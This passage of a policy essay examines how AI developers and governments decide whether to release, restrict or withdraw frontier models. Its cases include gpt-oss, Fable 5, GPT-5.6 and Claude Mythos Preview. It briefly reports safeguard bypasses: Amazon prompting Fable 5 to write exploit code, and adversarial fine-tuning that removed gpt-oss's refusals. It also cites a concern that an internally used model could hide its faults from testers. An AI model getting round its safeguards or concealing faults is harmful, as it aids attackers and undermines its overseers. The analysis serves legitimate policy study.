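Advance notice reduces this loss, and OpenAI now gives more of it. In May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice before retiring one model and 90 days' notice before retiring another. That works for an outdated model that does no harm, but 90 days' notice for a dangerous one would mean 90 more days of harm. A developer therefore needs a separate plan for emergencies and should tell users about it before they come to depend on the model.

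### The model that OpenAI could not take back

Two days before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years. It had planned the release for mid-July, but on 11 July Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted by Gizmodo (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes a similar remark by Aidan Clark, one of the company's research leaders: "This one can't be deprecated." The delay lasted about three weeks.

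Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, compare what developers can do about hosted models and about models that people run themselves. Their findings, together with those of the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give very different answers to the four questions:

| Question | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see the harm? | The developer can monitor how people use it | The developer can't see what people do with their own copies |
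| Can the developer withdraw access? | It can block a user, or change or remove the model for everyone | No, and a fix reaches only people who choose to install it |
| Can anyone repair the effects? | Records of use may help to trace the people affected | The developer can't trace misuse back to its source |
| How long does it take? | Often days, once the developer knows of a fault | Old copies can circulate indefinitely |

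OpenAI could not correct the release afterwards, so it tried to estimate the worst case beforehand. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They retrained the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. In biology, it was at most slightly better than open models already available to download.

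OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The model stayed below a fixed threshold and also passed a comparison with its competitors. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave the comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have few ways to intervene after release.

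This was a sensible way to prepare for an irreversible decision, but it has two weaknesses. The weights will stay the same while attackers' methods improve, so a test in 2025 can't show the worst that someone might do with the model in 2028. The comparison with other open models also lets risk build up from one release to the next, and companies can't reduce the total by withdrawing the models, as they could if the models were hosted.

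The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional". A company can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it can't make an open model private again. The framework therefore recommends more cautious thresholds for open models, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted product might rule out publishing the weights. It also asks developers to consider who might misuse the model, where people will deploy it and how well society could cope. Z.AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in keeping open releases possible, but it would also have to meet the stricter thresholds.

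Legal terms are a poor substitute for being able to withdraw a model. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. It also notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. When that happens, the more cautious developer's restraint achieves less than its own accounting might suggest.

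### The case for openness

A developer that can withdraw a model also has power over everyone who uses it. GPT-4o's users lost it overnight because OpenAI alone controlled access to it. If they had held copies of the weights, they could have kept the same version for as long as they could pay to run it. Solaiman and colleagues list this stability among the benefits of running a model locally. A clinic or small business that has carefully tested one version may choose an open model for this reason.

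AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a broader case, warning of a "digital feudalism" in which workers and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies. With open weights, outsiders can look for hidden flaws, specialists can adapt a model to their own field, and organisations can use it without sending private data to the developer. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that open models can serve speakers of less common languages, whom commercial developers may neglect.

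AI Frontiers concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release. But it argues that the developer is only one of several lines of defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can repair software, and suppliers can control the materials needed for weapons. AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only given good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce.

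Part of this argument is out of date. AI Frontiers wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but in September 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability met the company's Critical threshold. The demand for good evidence is also harder to accept for open models than for hosted ones, because the best evidence often comes from use, and by then it is too late to restrict an open model. *Beyond the Binary* similarly warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety. The worry about dependence on a few companies still applies, and an account that left it out would be biased towards hosted release.

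A developer could host a model first and publish the weights once it has learned more. In the two-period example, suppose that openness raises the value of a good model but makes a bad one no worse. Hosting the model for one period and then opening it only if it is good would be better than opening it at once, unless openness made a good model at least two thirds more valuable. If the chance of a bad model were only 1 percent, an increase in value of about 6 percent would be enough to justify opening it immediately. Much of the disagreement about open weights is therefore about how likely a particular model is to turn out badly.

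Hosting a model before publishing its weights would reveal more about ordinary use than about deliberate attacks. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, so months of trouble-free hosting would not show that the weights were safe to publish. The developer would still need to run tests like those of Wallace and colleagues.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

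A developer can also lose control of a hosted model. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Thieves could also post weights that a company never meant to share. A restricted release, such as that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, limits how many people can misuse a model before anyone notices, but if the weights leak, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them.

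Competitors can copy much of what a model does without its weights, for example by training a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a programming interface to steal information about a model. If the original developer withdraws its model, the imitations will remain, and so will any research that explains how to build another.

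Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the work it has already done. Programmers may have put its code into thousands of products, and any flaws in that code will stay there until someone finds them. A criminal who used the model to discover a weakness in a bank's software no longer needs the model to exploit it. Some losses can't be remedied, and if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe, it will be too late to prevent it by withdrawing the model.

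An assessor can allow for these limits by giving a release less credit for being reversible. In the two-period example, if leaked copies and imitations still caused half of the second period's harm after withdrawal, the release would be worth 9 instead of 12, the same as waiting. Harm before withdrawal matters even more. If a bad model did 100 units of damage in each period instead of 60, waiting would be worth 9 and the release only 8, even if the developer could withdraw the model completely at the end of the first period.

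The developer should have to provide evidence for the figures, such as the results of a rehearsed shutdown and dated records of past faults and repairs. OpenAI's release notes are useful evidence about errors in a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because an attacker has good reason to hide it and may finish before the developer notices.

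## Who is entitled to decide that a release is justified?

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted access to frontier models that their developers wanted to sell. An order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models off the market for more than two weeks, and a White House request led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers for 13 days. Either decision may have been sensible, but Congress had passed no law on when officials may hold back an AI model, and the officials did not publish their criteria.

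### Support and authority

Moore puts legitimacy and support in the same corner of his triangle because a manager needs both to keep working, but they are different things. Support depends on what people will back or put up with, and polls and sales figures can measure part of it. Legitimacy, in the sense of rightful authority, depends on whether the person deciding had the right to decide, for instance because a legislature granted the power and the person followed the rules attached to it. A judge who frees an unpopular defendant has this authority even though few people support the decision. A developer with 500 million happy users has plenty of support, but those users can't authorise it to endanger people who never signed up.

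A company may also agree to an official's request because it fears trouble if it refuses, and the request will then look well supported even if the official had no right to make it.

An outsider can better judge whether a decision-maker used authority properly by asking whom they heard from before deciding, and whether they stated their criteria in advance, published their reasons and allowed the people affected to appeal. A decision that meets all four tests can still be wrong, but people who disagree with it will know the basis for it and where to take their complaint.

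### The charge that managers decide for the public

Rod Rhodes and John Wanna subtitled their 2007 article criticising Moore with a phrase about rescuing responsible government from "the Platonic Guardians". Plato's guardians are unelected and rule because they are wise. In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Australia's, civil servants answer to ministers, ministers answer to parliament, and voters can remove the government. Rhodes and Wanna feared that a manager who goes looking for public value, and builds support for it among interest groups and the media, would escape this accountability and leave voters who disliked the result with nobody to vote out.

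Adam Dahl and Joe Soss made a different criticism in 2014, objecting to Moore's analogy with shareholder value. If value is something that managers produce, then public participation becomes a means of producing it, and a manager has no reason to consult citizens once consultation stops bringing information and goodwill. Dahl and Soss thought democracy was valuable as self-government, which includes open conflict over whose interests should count, and talk of one public value can hide who lost that conflict.

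John Alford replied in 2008 that Rhodes and Wanna had misrepresented Moore. He argued that Moore gives elected politicians a special place in the authorising environment, and that a manager whose minister refuses a proposal has to drop it. Alford also thought that politicians and officials had never been strictly divided into those who decide and those who obey. Officials already draft the options and fill the gaps in vague laws, so he thought they may as well do it openly. Moore's later work went further in this direction. It made citizens acting together the judge of value and counted the use of state authority as a cost.

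These replies answer Rhodes and Wanna better than they answer Dahl and Soss. An account can record that a group lost, but a manager still draws up the account and decides whether the consultation behind it was good enough.

### Companies without a minister

Alford's defence assumes that someone above the manager can say no, and that voters can remove that person. At an AI company, the chief executive answers to a board, and shareholders usually choose most of the board. The main businesses of OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the business affects. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that duty, not members of the public whom a model has harmed.

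A company can argue that it needs no public mandate to release a model, just as a carmaker needs none to sell a lawful product to willing buyers. This argument is good for most products and for most of what a chatbot does. It is weaker when the product endangers people who are not part of the sale, which is why carmakers have to meet safety standards that legislators have authorised.

Each company has set up a body to restrain its managers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under these conditions, the committee can halt a release even if the company's thresholds would permit it, and its chair may not sit on the board of the business. The directors of the business must consider only the mission on safety questions.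 The attorneys general have this influence because they protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. Unlike the committee, they are elected, but only by voters in two states, and they do not approve individual releases.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the public because its trustees choose their own successors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees gain the power to appoint a majority of directors over time, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust approves certain Risk Reports, but otherwise affects releases mainly through the directors it picks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei offers the trust as one example of separating power within a company and says the industry should explore mechanisms that go further.

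Both bodies can usefully slow down a chief executive who is in a hurry, but neither can speak for the public. Their members resemble Plato's guardians more closely than Moore's civil servants do, because they answer to no minister.

### The executive order and the order to Anthropic

Governments have an electoral mandate that companies lack, but they have to use it through a lawful procedure. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gives agencies 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it even to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the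 government select together. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, and it rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thinks officials have abused the process can't rely on the order in court.

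Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

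An official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks. The government gave Anthropic much less detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

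The other company was Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This account comes from a company with a lot of money at stake. If the government had published even a summary of its evidence, outsiders could have compared it with Anthropic's account.

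Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic objected that the decision to impose the controls had not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", though it never disputed that governments should be able to block unsafe models.

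### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been talking to the administration about GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. The White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

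OpenAI agreed and began the limited preview on 26 June, although its own threshold method would have allowed a wider release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. In the post, OpenAI also justifies a phased release on the grounds that tests can't capture every way someone might use a model. But it attributes the limited preview to the government's request, and objects to making such a process the default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems.

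The government approved access customer by customer, according to Bloomberg, as cited by The Next Web (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent a list of customers and received feedback on it, and that its executives said they couldn't share how the White House made its choices. There were roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI didn't name them. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

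This was not the process in the executive order, which officials had yet to design. The order describes voluntary testing access and a joint choice of partners. But in June, a company had just seen what could happen to a competitor that declined to pause.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He named the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick as participants. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public on 9 July, and it released them that day.

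Accounts differ on who decided that OpenAI could release GPT 5.6 widely. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the company alone decides the timing and scope of a release. If so, OpenAI chose to keep its best product from nearly all its customers for 13 days under an arrangement it publicly disliked.

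### How the decisions compare

| Decision-maker | Stated criteria | Published reasons | Right of appeal | Who was heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's framework, which the committee can go beyond | No general duty to publish | None for outsiders | Mainly the company and its advisers |
| Anthropic's trust | The company's mission and policy | The company publishes Risk Reports, but the trust need not explain itself | None for outsiders | Mainly the company and its advisers |
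| Commerce Department, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None published for AI models | Remarks by an unnamed official | Licence application, with limited court review | Amazon's findings reached officials first, and Anthropic answered them mostly after the order |
| White House, on GPT-5.6 | None published | Remarks by unnamed sources | None, since officially it made no decision | OpenAI, at length |

OpenAI got a much better hearing than Anthropic and a milder outcome. Yet the informal request to OpenAI was in one way harder to challenge than the formal order to Anthropic. Anthropic could apply for a licence and cite a letter with Lutnick's name on it. The main American export control statute exempts most decisions from ordinary court review, but a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A customer left off OpenAI's list had no formal decision to appeal, and perhaps no way of knowing that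 an official had objected.

None of these decision-makers appears to have consulted the people who would gain or lose most. By contrast, the BBC Trust published a provisional decision about video clips and invited anyone to comment.

European law shows that a government can act quickly and still explain itself. When the European Commission restricts a general-purpose model under the AI Act, it must state the exact grounds and tell the company what remedies it has. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Under similar rules, Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but the government would have had to put its reasons in writing, and the dispute over whether weaker models could do the same might have ended sooner.

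### Who should be able to block a release?

Amodei wants Congress to go further than the executive order. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The government could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would need protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

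Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. But the law Anthropic supported would also have let the government stop the company's own products, and Anthropic repeated its support for such a law after the government had restricted two of them.

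Limiting the power to four dangers also limits how far the government could use a public value account. An official couldn't block a model because it would put young people out of work or concentrate power in one firm. Moore's method would include those harms, and leaving them out of the decision is a real drawback. But each harm added to the list would give an official who dislikes a company another respectable reason to refuse. A legislature could address this by requiring a full account for every major release, while allowing officials to block a release only for a short list of dangers.

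Civil liberties lawyers have reasons to distrust even the narrow power. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who asks whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is expression protected by the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to requiring permission to publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing scheme, partly because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. It isn't clear that a court would treat a model like a film, particularly when officials cite national security. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A government that controls public releases may itself use models in this way.

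Other critics fear a political licence, which a company keeps by staying on good terms with the president. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports warnings that a system with no published criteria or appeals leaves officials free to choose who can enter the market. Anthropic's history makes this fear plausible. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle its dispute with the government.

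This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. The government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, although it was on better terms with that company, and officials gave a security reason both times. The government may have treated Anthropic more harshly only because Anthropic's models were already on sale. Without published criteria, though, neither the government nor its critics can show which explanation is right. The government's talks about taking a stake in OpenAI, which Altman confirmed in July were continuing, raised a different doubt. If it owned part of the company, the government would have a financial interest in OpenAI's releases, and perhaps in delays to its competitors' models.

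The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and chose to show it only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Its defenders cited national security and said the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." His distinction seems right, because an attacker could learn something from the test questions but very little from the rules on who decides, how long they have and how a company can object. Semafor reported that some in the industry also worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open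 Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system.

Fairly modest changes could improve this arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to move oversight to a civilian-led body, told Nolan (2026) that AI governance belongs where people can see and question it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* points out that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests, while the NSA keeps the final decision. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. A partner would need a specific security purpose for the model, the means to protect it and a log of its use, and the partner's commercial advantage would have to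 be in proportion to the public benefit. Under such criteria, a small water company could see whether it qualified and complain if a larger one was given access first.

### When any one developer can release

Even a well-meaning developer with a careful account may be the wrong one to decide alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2016 paper on what they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, and some estimates will be too high. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group. In one of the paper's examples, scientists have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at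 a conference.

Suppose five developers have similar models, and releasing one would leave the public $1 billion worse off. Each developer estimates the net value independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $1 billion. A developer favours release if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16 percent of the time. The table compares this harmful model with a good one that would leave the public $1 billion better off.

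| Who must favour release | Chance that the harmful model comes out | Chance that the good model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A single developer, if only one has the model | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five developers | 58% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

With five developers instead of one, the chance of a harmful release rises from 16 to 58 percent, even though no developer is greedier or more careless. In the last row, by contrast, everyone has a veto, so the most pessimistic person decides and the good model stays unreleased more often than not. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. If each part could have blocked the release, adding reviewers would have made a mistaken refusal more likely.

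Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The developers could share and discuss their evidence, although competitors who agree to hold back products may run into antitrust law. They could defer to a vote or to an institution with authority over all of them. Or each could correct for the curse on its own. A developer's decision to release matters only if the other four have decided against release, and their decisions would be evidence that its estimate is too high. In the example, the developers could bring the risk of a harmful release back down to 16 percent if each released only when it estimated a benefit of at least $825 million. At least one of the five would still release the good model about 98 percent of the time.

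The calculation assumes that the developers make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same flawed test, asking five of them is little better than asking one, and a majority vote gives much less protection than it does in the table. Commercial pressure makes this worse by pushing all the estimates in the same direction.

The curse is most serious for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse the most optimistic developer's decision to release. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the American framework that officials presented in August covered only closed models. The administration was soon considering extending it to open models, but even then it would be voluntary, and a developer in another country could publish its weights without consulting the US government.

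## What would a public value account have said about Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they would use it to repair their own systems and other important software. Anthropic's documents from that spring contain much of what an assessor would have needed to judge the decision.

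### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could find "zero-day" flaws, which a program's developers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It needed little human guidance and could often turn a flaw into a working attack. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing 1,507 known flaws, it scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

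However, the simulated networks had weak defences. The model failed a simulation of a system that runs industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox (a sealed environment for testing software).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. It promised to report publicly within 90 days.

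Anthropic's main reason was that attackers would soon have similar models from other developers, so defenders needed a head start. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but it set no date.

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale after weighing its usefulness to defenders against its usefulness to attackers. That is much closer to Moore's method than a yes-or-no test based on the catastrophic risks covered by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a test would probably have allowed general sale, because Anthropic rated those risks as low. According to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require the restriction.

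### The account as it looked in April

An assessor could have compared three options: general release, restricted release to the Glasswing partners, and no release. The table below was made for this reference using evidence from April. An entry is "measured" if someone had tested, counted or documented it, "estimated" if it depends on a judgement or inference, and "unknown" if there was no usable evidence.

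| | General release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to ordinary users** | Unknown. Better help with coding and research, but no figure for its value | Measured. None directly, since the terms allow only security work | Measured. None beyond models already on sale |
| **Benefits to security** | Estimated. Any defender can look for flaws, starting on the same day as attackers | Estimated. About 50 organisations look first, and their customers get the repairs | Estimated. Only the flaws that Anthropic finds and reports by itself |
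| **Harms** | Estimated. More and cheaper attacks until repairs catch up | Unknown. A leak, misuse by an insider, or more reports than maintainers can handle | Unknown. Flaws stay open until attackers find them with another model |
| **Who bears the harms** | Estimated. Organisations that repair slowly, and their customers and patients | Estimated. Software maintainers, and organisations outside the group | Estimated. Anyone using flawed software once rivals catch up |
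| **Correctability** | Estimated. Anthropic can cut off access, but attackers keep what they have learned | Estimated. The same, with far fewer users to watch | Estimated. Anthropic can release later but can't recover the lost time |
| **Authority** | Measured. Anthropic decides alone | Measured. Anthropic decides after talks with US officials | Measured. Anthropic decides alone |
| **Capacity** | Measured. Anthropic has no filters it trusts to stop attacks | Measured. More than 99 percent of the flaws found are still open | Unknown. Anthropic must keep thieves away from the model |

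The 99 percent figure comes from Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. The newsletter also reported that the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the model. The account omits Moore's line for the use of state authority because no government had ordered anything.

Only seven of the 21 entries are measured, and none of those seven gives the size of a benefit or harm. An assessor in April could describe the options fairly well but had to rank them mostly by judgement.

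### What decides the ranking

Restricted release is better than general release if the extra help to attackers would cost more than ordinary users would gain. Anthropic's announcement put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $42 billion a month. Suppose ten million people would have used Mythos Preview, and each would have gained $10 a month beyond what they paid and what Opus 4.6 already gave them. Both figures are invented. Users would gain $100 million a month, so general release would be better only if it raised the cost of cybercrime by less than about 0.24 percent compared with a restricted release. If each user gained $40 a month, the limit would be just under 1 percent. These limits hold for a delay of any length, as long as gains and losses build up evenly.

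A model that could break into a weakly defended company network by itself might well have caused an increase as small as a quarter of one percent, although criminals also have to choose victims and collect the money, which the tests didn't cover. A cautious assessor would probably still have ranked restricted release above general release. General release would have ranked higher if the model helped small firms defend themselves so well that cybercrime fell, even if users gained nothing else.

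The choice between restricted release and no release depends on how many flaws the partners repair in time and how much their access raises the chance of a leak. Suppose repairing every flaw in time would prevent $250 million of losses over six months, and a leak would raise the cost of cybercrime by 1 percent, or $2.5 billion, over the same period. No release would be better only if giving partners access added more than ten percentage points to the chance of a leak. Partners used the model over the internet without needing a copy of its weights, so an increase that large seems unlikely. But if they repaired only a fifth of the flaws in time, the benefit would fall to $50 million and the limit to two percentage points.

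### People outside the group

Small firms would get some protection without access. A dentist's office, for example, runs software from Microsoft or Apple and gets those companies' fixes through updates. But it gets no help with a booking system that a local programmer wrote ten years ago. The announcement included instructions for open-source maintainers to apply for access but no comparable route for small firms.

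Repairs can also put organisations at risk if they are slow to install them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A published repair is one such clue. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in a later test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A clinic that installs updates once a month could be in more danger just after a repair is published than it was while nobody knew about the flaw. For a few weeks, restricted release might be worse for that clinic than no release, even if it is better in the long run.

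Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, would have to deal with the reports. Anthropic offered free use of the model worth 25 times what it gave in cash to open-source groups. The model could help write repairs as well as find flaws, but someone still had to check each repair and decide whether to accept it.

All eleven named outside partners were based in the United States. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with widely used software is sensible because one repair protects many users. But an attack on the health records system of a country of five million people could never affect that many, however badly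 it hurt the country.

Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were about 0.1% of them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had early access, while some of their competitors did not. An assessor would record that under justice and fairness, even if the two companies were the best places to start.

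### The case against waiting

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. It recommends that a company delay public release only if it also slows the development and internal use of its models.

The argument starts with how a company uses a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If a company uses a model to build a more capable one, the first model can shape the goals of the second. This is dangerous if the first model has bad goals or serves only a few people. By the time testers examine the second model for public release, it may be able to hide its faults, or the company may be too committed to a race with competitors to stop.

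Delaying only the public release also widens the gap between what a company's staff can use and what everyone else can. Lawmakers and outside researchers then have less time to react, and a few people have tools that nobody else can match. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that giving access only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of full release, which teaches society more about what a model can do.

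The post also makes several points against its own position. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but finds the effect over one to five years less clear. Public release may also help rivals speed up their AI research, which the post calls "plausibly the biggest downside".

By this argument, the April table is incomplete, because Anthropic would keep using the model under all three options. In Anthropic's survey of its technical staff, respondents reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold over working without AI, although the company estimated that its overall research progress had less than doubled. "No release" would have kept that advantage inside one company and given outsiders almost nothing. It is therefore the worst of the three options on Bozeman's criterion of benefit hoarding, even though it might seem safe.

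The argument is weaker as a reason for releasing Mythos Preview in April. The post calls the risk of catastrophe from models at this level quite low, but that estimate doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a criminal shutting down a hospital. Attackers would have gained most in the first weeks, when nearly all the flaws were unpatched. Anthropic could reduce secrecy in other ways, and its system card of more than 240 pages told outsiders a good deal about a model they couldn't use. A restricted release with a published end date would have answered more of the objection.

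### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The estimate that partners would find many flaws held up well. Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by 22 May partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired.

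More figures are available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the early counts of reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for November. Both sets of counts cover several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
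|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

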